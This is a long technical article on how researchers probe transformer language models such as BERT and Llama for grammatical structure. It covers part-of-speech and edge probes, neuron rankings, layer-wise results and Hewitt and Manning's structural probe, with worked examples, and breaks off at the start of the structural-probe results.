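# Probing and principal component analysis of grammar in transformer language models, and the linguistic assumptions they build in

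## Transformer vectors, grammatical categories and the idea of a probe

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to words given the text around them. Almost all current ones use the transformer design, which represents text as vectors (long lists of numbers) and processes them in a series of steps. Developers train such a model to predict words in very large amounts of text, without giving it a grammar. The sentences it then produces are nearly always grammatical, which raises the question of what inside the model, if anything, corresponds to nouns, subjects or clauses.

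Researchers look for an answer in the vectors, mostly in one of two ways. In probing, they train a small classifier, the probe, to predict a grammatical property of a word from the model's vector for that word. In principal component analysis, they compute the directions along which the vectors vary most, without using grammatical labels, and then check whether those directions correspond to anything a linguist would recognise. Either way, they need to know what the vectors are and have a description of grammar to compare them with.

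### Hidden states, tokens and layers

Before a transformer processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of words. For example, the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-3 splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics" (Millière 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). Each token receives a starting vector that combines an entry for the token with a code for its position in the text. The transformer's layers then update all the vectors, one layer after another. A token's vector after a given layer is called a hidden state.

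Within a layer two things happen. The first is attention, which mixes information between tokens. Xiao and Zhu (2023), in *Introduction to Transformers*, write it as a weighted sum: for the token at position $i$, the layer computes

$$c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, h_j$$

where $h_j$ is the current vector at position $j$ and the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ are positive and add up to 1. The layer works out the weights afresh for every sentence, from how well the vectors at $i$ and $j$ match. In practice it runs several such sums side by side ("attention heads"), each on its own learned transformation of the vectors. The second step is a small feed-forward network, FFN, which works on each token separately. In the original transformer the whole update is

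$$h_i' = \mathrm{LNorm}(h_i + c_i), \qquad h_i^{\text{next}} = \mathrm{LNorm}\big(h_i' + \mathrm{FFN}(h_i')\big)$$

where LNorm rescales a vector to a standard range. Both steps add their result to what was already there, so a hidden state usually keeps much of the word it started from while it accumulates material from the context. And since attention is the only step that moves anything between positions, whatever the vector for a noun contains about the noun's verb must have come through those weights.

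The smaller standard version of BERT, a model Google released in 2018, has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers each. If each of the seven words in "The keys to the cabinet are rusty" is a single token, BERT produces 84 hidden states for the sentence, including 12 for "keys". A researcher studying what information BERT encodes about "keys" can choose among those 12.

Linguists annotate words, but the model has a vector for each token, so researchers have to reduce the three vectors for a rarer word like "linguistics" to one. They commonly average them, $(h_1 + h_2 + h_3)/3$, or keep only the first or the last. The choice matters more in some models than in others, because models differ in which positions the attention sum covers.

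In BERT the sum runs over the whole sentence. BERT learns to fill in blanked-out words, so the context on both sides of a token is useful. GPT and Llama models learn to predict the next token, and their sum covers only the token itself and those before it. In these models the hidden state for "ling" is therefore the same whatever fragments follow, which makes the first fragment a poor stand-in for the word.

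The same restriction applies to grammar. In "The keys to the cabinet are rusty", "to" is a preposition, while in "The keys to open the cabinet are rusty", it marks an infinitive. BERT can have different vectors for the two. A left-to-right model has exactly the same vector for "to" in both sentences, at every layer, since the words up to that point are identical. A probe's failure to distinguish the two uses at that point does not show a gap in the model's grammar, because the words that distinguish them come later.

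### Parts of speech, phrases and dependency trees

The oldest grammatical categories are parts of speech, classes such as noun and adjective that linguists use to sort words by their behaviour. Most probing work now takes its categories from Universal Dependencies (UD), an annotation scheme that many researchers maintain for use across languages. *Universal Dependencies* (de Marneffe, Manning and colleagues, 2021) sets out the scheme's 17 parts of speech, which stay close to the traditional ones but separate, for instance, proper from common nouns and auxiliary from main verbs.

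Words also group into larger units. In a phrase-structure analysis, brackets enclose each unit, and units sit inside other units:

(Sentence (Noun phrase The keys (Prepositional phrase to (Noun phrase the cabinet))) (Verb phrase are rusty))

A dependency analysis has no such units. It links each word directly to one other word, its head, which is roughly the word that it modifies or completes. One word, the root, has no head within the sentence. The result is a tree, and for the example sentence UD's rules give six links:

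| Word | Part of speech | Head | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | determiner | keys | determiner |
| keys | noun | rusty | subject |
| to | adposition (preposition) | cabinet | case marker |
| the | determiner | cabinet | determiner |
| cabinet | noun | keys | nominal modifier |
| are | auxiliary | rusty | copula |
| rusty | adjective | none | root |

Millière describes a 2016 experiment by Linzen and colleagues that tested verb agreement with sentences of this shape, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". The verb has to agree with "keys", but "cabinet" is closer to it and is singular. A model that relied on the nearest noun would choose "is". In the tree, "keys" depends directly on "rusty" and "cabinet" is one step further down, so the noun closest to the predicate in the tree is not the closest in word order.

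Two entries in the table may surprise a reader who learned grammar at school. The root is "rusty" and not the verb "are", and "to" depends on "cabinet" instead of introducing it. Both follow from UD's general policy of making content words the heads and attaching function words to them. The Universal Dependencies *cop* guidelines likewise make "honest" the root of "Bill is honest". The maintainers justify this by pointing to languages like Russian, where the equivalent sentence often has no verb. If "is" were the root in English, the two languages would have different trees for the same statement. The Universal Dependencies *nmod* guidelines for English attach "for" to "children" in "toys for children", just as "to" is attached to "cabinet". This policy also makes English trees match Finnish ones. For "from the room", de Marneffe and colleagues give the single Finnish word "huoneesta", whose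 ending means "from". Because UD attaches "from" to "room" in English, the link between the verb and the room is the same in both languages.

These are reasons of convenience for comparing languages, and other linguists weigh them differently. The Universal Dependencies maintainers acknowledge on the project's *Syntax* page that their treatment of function words is "at odds with many versions of dependency grammar". Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD), a variant of the scheme, makes "are" the root and "cabinet" a dependent of "to".

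Even within one scheme, annotators sometimes have to choose an analysis that the facts of the language don't determine. De Marneffe and colleagues give an example from Swedish. After *kunde* ("could"), speakers cannot insert the infinitive marker *att*, so *kunde* counts as an auxiliary and depends on the verb that follows. After *gillade* ("liked"), *att* is obligatory, so *gillade* is a main verb and heads the sentence. After *började* ("began"), *att* is optional. The annotators must still choose one tree, and their choice, which de Marneffe and colleagues call "somewhat arbitrary", determines which of the two verbs is the root. Researchers who later train a probe on that treebank see only the chosen tree and not the uncertainty behind it.

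A treebank is a collection of sentences with such annotations. Researchers can download UD's treebanks and use the annotations as labels for a probe, and the size of the collection is a large part of its appeal. Universal Dependencies' *Download UD treebanks* page records growth from 10 treebanks in January 2015 to 339, covering 186 languages, in November 2025. The May 2026 release contains 2,337,062 sentences, according to Universal Dependencies (2026).

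### The general scheme

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives a notation that covers nearly all of this work. A model $f$ takes an input $x$, here a sentence. Its output at layer $l$ is $f_l(x)$, the set of hidden states for that sentence. The researcher has a dataset of inputs paired with labels, $\{x^{(i)}, z^{(i)}\}$, where $z$ is the property of interest. The probe $g$ is a second, much smaller model that maps the hidden states to a predicted label:

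$$g: f_l(x) \mapsto \hat{z}$$

Suppose the property is part of speech and the layer is BERT's sixth. The researcher runs a treebank through BERT, stores the sixth-layer vector of every word, and pairs each vector with the annotators' tag, so the vector for "keys" is paired with "noun" and the vector for "rusty" with "adjective". Training then adjusts the parameters of $g$ to make its predictions match the tags as closely as possible, while the parameters of $f$ stay fixed. The researcher then applies the probe to sentences it was not trained on and reports a score, usually the share of words it tags correctly. For a property that involves two words, such as whether "keys" depends on "rusty", the probe takes two hidden states.

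Belinkov writes a probe's score as a function of the probe, the model, the model's training data and the probe's training data. Changing any of these can raise or lower the score. A tagging accuracy of 95% from BERT's sixth layer therefore depends on the kind of classifier and the set of annotations as well as on the layer.

### Where the idea came from

Belinkov traces the approach to 2015, when Köhn, and separately Gupta and colleagues, trained classifiers on word embeddings, an older technology that gives each word the same vector in every context. In 2016, Shi, Padhi and Knight extended the approach to networks that process whole sentences. They classified the hidden states of a translation system by their grammatical properties to find out how much syntax it had learned without anyone building it in.

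In the same year, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, examined vectors that represent whole sentences. They trained classifiers on 150,000 Wikipedia sentences to recover how long a sentence was, whether it contained a given word, and which of two words came first. With vectors from a recurrent network (an earlier design that processes words one at a time), the best classifier got the order right in 91% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. They assumed that if no classifier can predict a property from a vector, the vector does not encode it, or not in a usable way.

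In the same experiment, Adi and colleagues also tested sentence vectors that were plain averages of word vectors. An average is the same whatever the order of the words, yet the classifier identified which of two words came first 70% of the time, 20 points above chance. They attribute this to the tendency of some words to come before others, which the classifier could exploit because it also received the vectors of the two words.

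Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used the word "probe" for classifiers of this kind and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They worked on image recognition. In the network ResNet-50, a probe trained to name the object in a picture was wrong 99% of the time when it had only the raw input, and 31% of the time at the last layer they tested. Each layer has only the output of the one before to work with, so later layers cannot contain more information about the picture, but they can present it in a form that the probe can use more easily. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion and the same file printed as hexadecimal code. The code contains everything in the picture, but a person could not quickly find the lion in it. A probe with a simple form measures how accessible a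 property is in this sense, rather than whether the information is present.

### What researchers have studied

Work on grammar in transformers grew quickly after Google released BERT. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) systematically reviews the literature up to July 2025. It keeps 337 of 636 candidate papers, with 1,015 individual results, and sorts them by method. Behavioural studies look only at a model's output, for example whether it gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". Probing studies decode information from the hidden states. Mechanistic studies examine or alter the model's internal parts to find which ones produce the behaviour.

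Of the 337 articles, 69% tested only English and 91% included it. BERT accounts for 30% of the results, or 58% with its variants. The most common topics are dependency and constituency parsing, agreement and parts of speech, for which annotations are easy to get. Much less work covers phenomena that involve both syntax and meaning, such as which noun a pronoun can refer to. General statements about "grammar in language models" therefore rest largely on English tests of one family of models from 2018 and 2019. The chatbots that people now use are mostly left-to-right models, on which Graichen and colleagues found hardly any studies that used probing alone.

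Probing has also become less common. The number of papers of all kinds peaked in 2022, and probing studies of models that read in both directions fell from 24 that year to 9 in 2023. Graichen and colleagues suggest that researchers had become more aware of probing's limits, and they single out Belinkov's critique as influential. Their count probably exaggerates the fall, because they classed any study that looked into a model's internal workings as mechanistic rather than as probing, even if it also trained probes.

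Annotators choose a set of classes or a type of tree before anyone looks at the model, and a probe can only sort vectors into those classes or link them into that type of tree. Critics argue that a probe's success may therefore reflect the annotators' choices more than any grammar the model has.

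## Training a classifier to predict grammatical labels

How far that criticism holds depends on how researchers build their probes. The simplest probes predict parts of speech from the hidden states of a single layer.

### A part-of-speech probe, step by step

Suppose a researcher has the sixth-layer hidden state of every word in a treebank, each paired with the annotators' tag. The researcher sets some sentences aside for testing and fits a classifier to the rest, usually a softmax classifier. For every tag $k$ it has a list of weights $w_k$, as long as the hidden state, and one extra number $b_k$. It computes a score for each tag and turns the scores into probabilities:

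$$s_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k, \qquad p(k \mid h) = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

With UD's 17 tags and BERT's 768 numbers per hidden state, the probe has 13,073 parameters, against about 110 million in BERT itself. Training looks for the weights that minimise the cross-entropy loss over the $N$ training words,

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p\big(z^{(i)} \mid h^{(i)}\big)$$

where $z^{(i)}$ is the annotators' tag for word $i$. The loss is small when the probe gives that tag a high probability.

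In an invented example with three tags and three numbers per hidden state, the vector for "keys" in "The keys to the cabinet are rusty" is $h = (1.2, -0.4, 0.8)$, and every $b_k$ is zero.

| Tag | Weights | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| noun | (2.0, 0.5, 1.0) | 2.4 − 0.2 + 0.8 = 3.0 | 0.84 |
| verb | (1.0, 1.0, 0.5) | 1.2 − 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.2 | 0.14 |
| adjective | (−1.0, 0.5, 1.0) | −1.2 − 0.2 + 0.8 = −0.6 | 0.02 |

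The probe predicts "noun", and the loss for this word is $-\log 0.84 \approx 0.18$. If the annotators had tagged the word as a verb, the loss would have been 1.98. Training then adds a multiple of $(y_k - p_k)\,h$ to each $w_k$, where $y_k$ is 1 for the annotators' tag and 0 for the others. If the multiple is 1, the noun weights become (2.19, 0.44, 1.13). After the other two sets of weights are also updated, the probability of "noun" rises to 0.91. Real training uses much smaller multiples and goes through the data several times.

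"Keys" can also be a verb, as in "She keys in the code". If BERT's vector for "keys" in that sentence were (0.2, 2.0, 0.2), the weights in the table would give "verb" 0.57 and "noun" 0.28. The probe can separate the two uses only if BERT gives them different vectors.

Researchers then score the trained probe on the test sentences. Most words in these sentences also appear in the training sentences, so part of the probe's score can come from memorising each word's usual tag. Researchers check for this with control tasks that use random labels. To compare layers, they train a new probe for each one. The smaller BERT requires 13 probes, including one for "layer 0", the token vectors that enter the first layer.

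In *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022) trained probes to predict whether a word begins, continues or ends a phrase. The probes did worst on layer 0 and best on the middle layers. Accuracy fell again in the last layers, which they attribute to the influence of the word-prediction task. Graichen and colleagues looked at 56 studies that report where probing works best, and the middle layers were the most common answer. Most of these studies describe syntax as easier to recover there, without claiming that it is absent elsewhere.

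A softmax classifier is linear, which means that it can separate two tags only along a flat boundary. Suppose the first two numbers in a noun's vector were always both high or both low, while a verb had one high and one low. No weighted sum of the two numbers would tell nouns from verbs. A multilayer probe can do it, because it first computes a set of intermediate values:

$$s = W_2 \max(0,\, W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

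The extra power of a nonlinear probe makes a good result harder to interpret, because the probe itself may have computed the category from simpler information in the vector. Arps and colleagues chose linear probes for this reason.

### Relations between two words

Many grammatical labels belong to a pair of words or to a phrase. *What Do You Learn from Context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) introduced edge probing, which uses a single probe design for all these cases. The researcher marks one or two spans of text, and the probe predicts a label for them. For the spans "keys" and "rusty" in the example sentence, the correct label is "subject".

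The probe first reduces each of the two spans to one vector, a weighted sum of the hidden states inside it. It then joins the two vectors end to end and passes the result through a two-layer network, which gives each label $k$ a score $s_k$. The probe converts each score to a separate probability, $1/(1+e^{-s_k})$, instead of applying a softmax across labels, so a pair of spans can have several labels at once. The probe has no access to hidden states outside the spans, so it can use information about the rest of the sentence only if the language model has already encoded it in the hidden states inside them.

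Tenney and colleagues ran eight such tasks. To measure how much context contributes, they trained the same probe on the token vectors from before the model's first layer. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of predicted labels that are right with the share of true labels that the probe finds.

| Task | Token vectors only | BERT-large (24 layers) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 88.1 | 96.9 | 8.8 |
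| Type of phrase | 69.0 | 87.0 | 18.0 |
| Dependency relation | 80.2 | 95.4 | 15.2 |
| Semantic role (who did what to whom) | 76.5 | 92.3 | 15.8 |
| Coreference (whether two phrases refer to the same thing) | 75.7 | 91.4 | 15.7 |
| Properties of participants, such as awareness | 79.6 | 85.8 | 6.2 |

"What do you learn from context?" (Tenney et al., 2019) concluded that context improves word vectors mainly for syntax and less for meaning. This conclusion fits ELMo, an older recurrent model used in most of the paper's comparisons, better than BERT-large, where context helps with coreference as much as with dependency relations.

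Further experiments on ELMo showed how much of the gain comes from nearby words. A probe given the token vectors of one neighbour on each side closed 72% of the gap between isolated token vectors and the full model, averaged over tasks. With two neighbours on each side, it matched the full model at labelling types of phrase. ELMo's score for dependency relations fell by only 7 points between adjacent words and words eight tokens further apart, while the scores of the small-window probes fell quickly with distance.

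The probe scored 95.4 at naming dependency relations when the researchers gave it each word together with its correct head. This is not a parsing score, because the probe did not have to find the head, which is a large part of parsing.

How a probe combines two vectors affects what it can detect. Many researchers have averaged them, but Arps and colleagues got significantly better results in all their experiments by joining them end to end. The algebra suggests why. For words $a$ and $b$, a linear probe on the joined vectors computes

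$$s_k = u_k \cdot h_a + v_k \cdot h_b$$

with separate weights for each word. A probe on the average computes $w_k \cdot (h_a + h_b)/2$, which is the special case where $u_k$ and $v_k$ are equal. The average of "keys" and "cabinet" is the same whichever comes first, so the probe cannot tell which word modifies the other. Values also cancel out, since 1 and 3 have the same average as 2 and 2. Even the joined version only adds up separate contributions from the two words. To test whether the vectors match each other in some respect, a probe needs a hidden layer or a bilinear score, $h_a^\top B_k h_b$, which multiplies them.

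In this comparison, the probe had to label the smallest phrase containing both words, choosing among 28 labels. For "keys" and "cabinet" that phrase is a noun phrase, and for "cabinet" and "rusty" it is the whole sentence. With the two words' joined vectors from RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, the probe was right 82.8% of the time. It was right 66.5% of the time with only the left word's vector and 40.8% with only the right word's. English phrases tend to branch to the right, so the left word is usually closer to the phrase being labeled. A good part of a probe's score on a relation between two words can therefore come from just one of them.

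Arps and colleagues also recovered whole phrase-structure trees without giving the classifiers any spans. For each pair of neighbouring words, one linear classifier predicted the label of the smallest phrase containing both, and another predicted whether that phrase was deeper or higher in the tree than the previous pair's. A third classifier handled single-word phrases. The trees had an F1 score of 82.6 with RoBERTa, compared with 51.4 for a BERT whose layers had random weights. The score was still 72.8 when the researchers made the sentences nonsensical by replacing two thirds of the words with others from the same grammatical contexts, so the classifiers did not depend mainly on plausible meaning.

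### Looking for a property in a few neurons

A hidden state in the smaller BERT has 768 numbers, which researchers call neurons. Intrinsic probing aims to find out whether a property such as grammatical number or tense is spread over all of them or concentrated in a few. Checking every subset is impossible, since there are about $2 \times 10^{22}$ ways to choose just ten neurons out of 768, so researchers rank the neurons and test the highest-ranked ones.

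One way to rank them is to train a linear probe and sort the neurons by the size of their weights. The training loss usually includes two penalties:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \log P_\theta\big(z^{(i)} \mid h^{(i)}\big) + \lambda_1 \lVert\theta\rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$$

An L1 penalty on the classifier's weights pushes many of them to zero and so favours a few neurons, while an L2 penalty favours spreading the weight over neurons that carry similar information. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues proposed an alternative in 2020 that assumes the vectors for each label follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. After estimating each label's mean and covariance once, a researcher can test any subset of neurons without retraining, by dropping the entries for all other neurons from the mean and covariance. The method starts with the most informative neuron and keeps adding the one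 that most improves prediction.

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, compared these two rankings with a third that uses no probe. It scores each neuron by averaging its values for words with each label and adding up the differences between these averages. Antverg and Belinkov tested 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer, mostly with multilingual BERT. In the ranking without a probe, 70 of the top 100 neurons for number in Spanish were also in the top 100 for French, compared with about 13 expected by chance.

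Researchers usually judge a ranking of neurons by training the probe that produced it on the top neurons and reporting the accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov also found a flaw in this method, which is that a strong probe can do well with badly chosen neurons. When they paired each probe with the other methods' rankings, about half of the 156 cases gave odd results. In some, the Gaussian probe was more accurate with random neurons, or even with those it ranked lowest, than the linear probe was with its own top neurons. In others, where the Gaussian assumption fitted the data poorly, the linear probe outperformed the Gaussian probe despite the same handicap. With few neurons, the linear probe was also more accurate on the Gaussian method's selection than on its own. High accuracy may therefore mean only that the probe is good, or that many subsets of neurons encode the property. Arps and colleagues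 saw signs of such redundancy in their phrase task, where 20 to 30% of the neurons were enough to match the accuracy of the full vectors, and it made little difference whether they used the top neurons, the bottom ones or a random selection.

Neurons that are useful for probing may matter little to the language model's predictions. Antverg and Belinkov ranked neurons by several methods, then shifted the values of the top-ranked ones to see whether BERT's output changed, for example from "makes" to "made". In most cases, the ranking that used no probe produced more such changes than the others, and with fewer neurons, although it usually did worse in the probing tests.

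### BERT and the classical pipeline

The best-known result from classifier probes concerns the order in which a model's layers represent linguistic information. Before neural networks became standard, language-processing software usually worked as a pipeline, in which one program tagged parts of speech, the next parsed the sentence, and later ones identified names, semantic roles and coreference. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) applied edge probing to the 24-layer BERT to test whether its layers follow the same sequence, using two measures of where in the network each kind of information is found.

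For the first measure, the probe received a weighted mix of all layers,

$$h_i = \gamma \sum_{\ell=0}^{24} s^{(\ell)} h_i^{(\ell)}$$

and learned the weights $s^{(\ell)}$, which are positive and add up to 1, along with its other parameters. The average layer, $\sum_\ell \ell\, s^{(\ell)}$, then shows how high up the most useful layers are for that task.

For the second, they trained a series of probes, the first with only layer 0, the next with layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the top. If $\Delta^{(\ell)}$ is the improvement in score from adding layer $\ell$, the "expected layer" is

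$$\frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{24} \ell\, \Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{24} \Delta^{(\ell)}}$$

Suppose a network had only three layers and the scores for layers 0 to 3 were 80, 88, 92 and 94. The improvements would be 8, 4 and 2, and the expected layer would be $(8 + 8 + 6)/14 \approx 1.6$. This calculation leaves out the cases that the probe already gets right at layer 0, which for parts of speech were 89% of the tags.

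Both measures gave the same order, from earlier to later layers: parts of speech, phrases, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. However, most of the improvement in scores came in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues suggest that the model can guess many cases early from shallow cues and that only the hard ones need the later layers. Each task's average layer may therefore partly reflect how many hard cases its dataset contains. Names of people, places and organisations fitted the order less well, since many were solved at layer 1 and the rest were spread across many later layers.

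The order also did not always hold in individual sentences. In a baseball report that begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes on the lower layers labelled "toronto" as a place. The label changed to an organisation, the team, only after the probes had identified "toronto" as the thing being "smoked". In a strict pipeline, the program for names would have finished before the one for semantic roles started.

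Tenney and colleagues described their work as exploratory and warned that finding a pattern does not show how the model uses it. According to Graichen and colleagues, some later studies describe gradual, overlapping changes from surface cues to deeper structure, rather than a strict pipeline with a separate module for each step. The 2019 probes could not have revealed a very different organisation, because all eight tasks came from the classical pipeline. The experiment could put those tasks in order but could not discover a stage that the pipeline lacks.

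### Results across many models and phenomena

Most early studies covered a few tasks and one or two models. In *Holmes*, Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues reviewed 274 of these studies and found that part-of-speech tagging, the most popular task, had been tried on only 23% of the models. They then assembled 208 English datasets and ran linear probes on 59 models, the largest being the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, from 2023.

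The probes did better on word forms and syntax than on meaning, reasoning or the structure of longer texts. Waldis and colleagues think this is because word forms and syntax often depend on neighbouring words, as when a noun follows "the". Larger models generally did better. Training models to follow instructions improved their results for word forms and syntax on average but slightly lowered them for meaning.

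Waldis and colleagues also found a large difference between types of model. Among models with up to 220 million parameters, those that read in both directions, like BERT, beat other models in 52% of comparisons, while left-to-right models did so in only 21%. Even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave less consistent part-of-speech results for very common words than BERT did. They attribute this to the missing right-hand context. In "The keys to open the cabinet", for example, a left-to-right model processes "to" without seeing "open".

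Their probes used only the last layer, where syntax is usually harder to recover than in the middle layers, so the scores probably understate what the models encode. But the choice of layer does not obviously explain the gap between the two types of model. In the 2019 edge-probing experiments, switching from the top layer to a mix of all layers raised the average score by similar amounts, 1.2 points for the left-to-right GPT and 1.5 for the BERT of similar size.

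Graichen and colleagues compared results across the literature and found that 85% of 147 probing studies reported recovering syntactic information. This rate hardly differed between phenomena, but models' performance on behavioural tests, which examine their output, did differ. They collected more than 1,500 accuracy scores on these tests from 76 studies covering 113 languages. They then fitted a regression with the phenomenon, the type of model and the language's level of digital resources as predictors, allowing for differences between individual models and studies.

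Accuracy was about 12 percentage points above average for parts of speech and other properties of single words, and 11 points above for agreement, though one study supplied 77% of the agreement scores. Accuracy was about 9 points below average for argument structure (which participants a verb takes and how they appear in the sentence) and for negation, a category that includes words like "ever", which normally need a negative context. Accuracy rose by 6 to 7 points with each step up on a scale of language resources.

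Probing studies report success about as often for phenomena that models handle badly as for those they handle well. Graichen and colleagues take this as further evidence that successful probing doesn't reliably show how good a model's syntactic representations are or whether the model uses them. However, they sorted each study into success, mixed results or failure, which hides differences of degree, and their results may be skewed if journals and conferences favour successes. Holmes compared scores under the same conditions and did find differences, at least between syntax and meaning.

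### What the design fixes in advance

The softmax formula assumes a fixed list of categories. Its probabilities add up to 1 over that list, so every word gets one of the listed tags, and the results can't reveal a category that is missing. The Penn Treebank, an older collection of annotated English, has separate tags for singular and plural nouns. A probe trained on it has to give "keys" and "cabinet" different tags, while a probe trained on UD's parts of speech has to give them the same one. Both can succeed on the same hidden states, because the UD probe can give no weight to whatever distinguishes singular from plural. High accuracy with 17 tags is therefore not evidence that the model divides words into 17 classes.

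The treebank also determines what counts as a word, since researchers reduce the token vectors to one vector for each treebank word. A tagging probe then labels each word of "in spite of" separately, even if the model processes the phrase as a single item.

The loss function also assumes that each word has exactly one correct tag. "Fun" behaves like a noun in "we had fun" and more like an adjective in "a fun party", and speakers differ on whether "funner" is a word. If a model's vector for "fun" lay between those of typical nouns and typical adjectives, a probe might give each tag a probability of 0.5. The loss function would penalize this by 0.69 whichever tag the annotators had chosen, even if the uncertainty accurately described the word. Waldis and colleagues write that the labels in their datasets are "typically" unambiguous. Such labels suit the method, but they leave open how models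 represent words with ambiguous labels.

Annotators decide which answers count as correct. In edge probing they also determine the input, because the probe receives the phrases and heads they marked. The training and test sentences normally come from the same treebank, so a consistent convention appears in both. If Swedish annotators always treat *började* ("began") as a main verb, a probe can learn to do the same and be scored as correct. It could have learned to treat the word as an auxiliary if the annotators had always done that instead.

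## Recovering a syntax tree from distances between word vectors

An edge probe that names dependency relations receives each word together with its head, so it does not have to find the tree itself. In 2019 John Hewitt and Christopher Manning of Stanford University introduced the structural probe, which recovers the tree from hidden states. The probe learns a measure of distance between hidden states that is small for words close together in the syntax tree. A simple procedure then turns the distances into a tree. *Understanding Language Models Through Discovery and by Design* (Hewitt, 2024) reprints the paper and comments on the work that followed it.

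### Tree distance and vector distance

The distance between two words in a tree is the number of links on the path between them. In the UD tree for "The keys to the cabinet are rusty", "keys" and "rusty" are one link apart, although four words stand between them in the sentence. "Cabinet" and "are" are next to each other in the sentence but three links apart in the tree, because the path between them runs through "keys" and "rusty". A table of all such distances is enough to recover the whole tree except the direction of the links, because two words are linked exactly when their distance is 1.

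Tracking these distances could help a language model with meaning as well as with verb agreement. Stanford NLP's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", where the noun nearest to "was" is "store", but the chef is the one who has no food.

Hidden states also encode much besides syntax, so the plain distance between two of them is unlikely to match the tree. The structural probe therefore multiplies each hidden state by a matrix $B$ before measuring:

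$$d_B(u,v) = \lVert B(h_u - h_v) \rVert^2$$

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, so the formula adds up the squares of its entries. If $B$ has $k$ rows, it reduces a hidden state of 768 numbers to $k$ numbers. The rank of $B$, the number of independent directions it keeps, is at most $k$. With $k = 64$, the probe has 49,152 parameters. It uses the same $B$ for every sentence.

Training adjusts $B$ to bring these distances as close as possible to the distances $d_T$ in the annotators' trees:

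$$\min_B \sum_s \frac{1}{|s|^2} \sum_{u,v} \big|\, d_T(u,v) - d_B(u,v) \,\big|$$

The inner sum covers all pairs of words in sentence $s$. Dividing by the square of the sentence's length $|s|$ stops long sentences, which have many more pairs, from dominating the total. The formula does not use relation labels such as "subject".

### Why the distance is squared

Hewitt and Manning found by experiment that the squared distance worked better than the plain one. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, gave a mathematical reason. They proved that any tree fits exactly into a space with squared distances if each link gets its own direction, perpendicular to all the others, and a length of 1. Start with the root at zero and take one step for each link. For four words of the example, with $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$ as the perpendicular steps, this gives:

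| Word | Position | Links from the root |
|---|---|---|
| rusty | $0$ | 0 |
| keys | $e_1$ | 1 |
| are | $e_2$ | 1 |
| cabinet | $e_1 + e_3$ | 2 |

The difference between the vectors for "cabinet" and "are" is $e_1 + e_3 - e_2$. By Pythagoras's theorem, its squared length is $1 + 1 + 1 = 3$, the number of links between the two words. A sentence of $n$ words needs $n-1$ such directions. A model wouldn't have to assign them in advance, since random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

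Plain Euclidean distances between word vectors cannot match the distances in the full tree, where "keys" is linked to "The", "cabinet" and "rusty". Each of these three words should be at distance 1 from "keys" and 2 from the other two. But two points that are each 1 away from "keys" and 2 away from each other must lie on opposite sides of it, and three points cannot all be opposite one another.

This does not fully explain why squaring works so well. The L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences between coordinates, also gives $1 + 1 + 1 = 3$ for "cabinet" and "are". Hewitt calls it an open question why squared distance does better than L1.

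Hewitt and Manning used the same geometry to recover the direction of the links. With the root at zero, the squared length of a word's vector equals the word's depth, the number of links between it and the root. They therefore trained a second probe, with its own matrix, to make $\lVert Bh \rVert^2$ match each word's depth. The depths give the direction of each link, because the head is whichever of the two words is nearer the root.

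The fit is only approximate in BERT. Coenen and colleagues applied Hewitt and Manning's matrix to BERT-large and found that the average squared distance between two linked words varied with their grammatical relation. It was about 1.2 between a verb and its particle and about 2.5 between a verb and its passive auxiliary, where a perfect fit would give 1 for both. They suggest that BERT's syntax has a quantitative side that dependency grammar lacks. The distances could also differ because a linear map fits some relations badly.

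### From distances to links

For a new sentence, the trained probe predicts a distance for every pair of words. Researchers then compute the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. Prim's algorithm finds it by starting from any word and repeatedly adding the shortest link to a word outside the tree so far. Suppose a probe predicted these distances:

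| Pair | Links in the UD tree | Predicted distance |
|---|---|---|
| are, rusty | 1 | 0.8 |
| keys, cabinet | 1 | 0.9 |
| keys, rusty | 1 | 1.3 |
| cabinet, rusty | 2 | 1.2 |
| keys, are | 2 | 1.9 |
| cabinet, are | 3 | 2.4 |

Starting from "are", the algorithm adds "rusty" (0.8), then attaches "cabinet" to "rusty" (1.2) and "keys" to "cabinet" (0.9). The tree recovers two of the three annotated links, but it connects the predicate "rusty" to the nearer noun, "cabinet", instead of to its subject, "keys". The undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), the share of annotated links that the predicted tree recovers, is 67%.

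Hewitt and Manning's other measure is a rank correlation. For each word, it ranks the other words by predicted distance and by tree distance, then compares the two rankings. For "cabinet" the predicted order is "keys", "rusty", "are", the same as in the tree, so the correlation is 1 despite the wrong link. For "rusty" it is 0. UUAS depends mainly on which words are closest to each other, while the rank correlation also depends on whether the probe orders distant pairs correctly.

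### Results for ELMo and BERT

Hewitt and Manning trained and tested the probe on the Penn Treebank, with trees in Stanford Dependencies, a forerunner of UD. They compared the trained models with baselines that contain useful information about words or positions but should not contain a parse. The last column gives the share of sentences in which the depth probe found the root.

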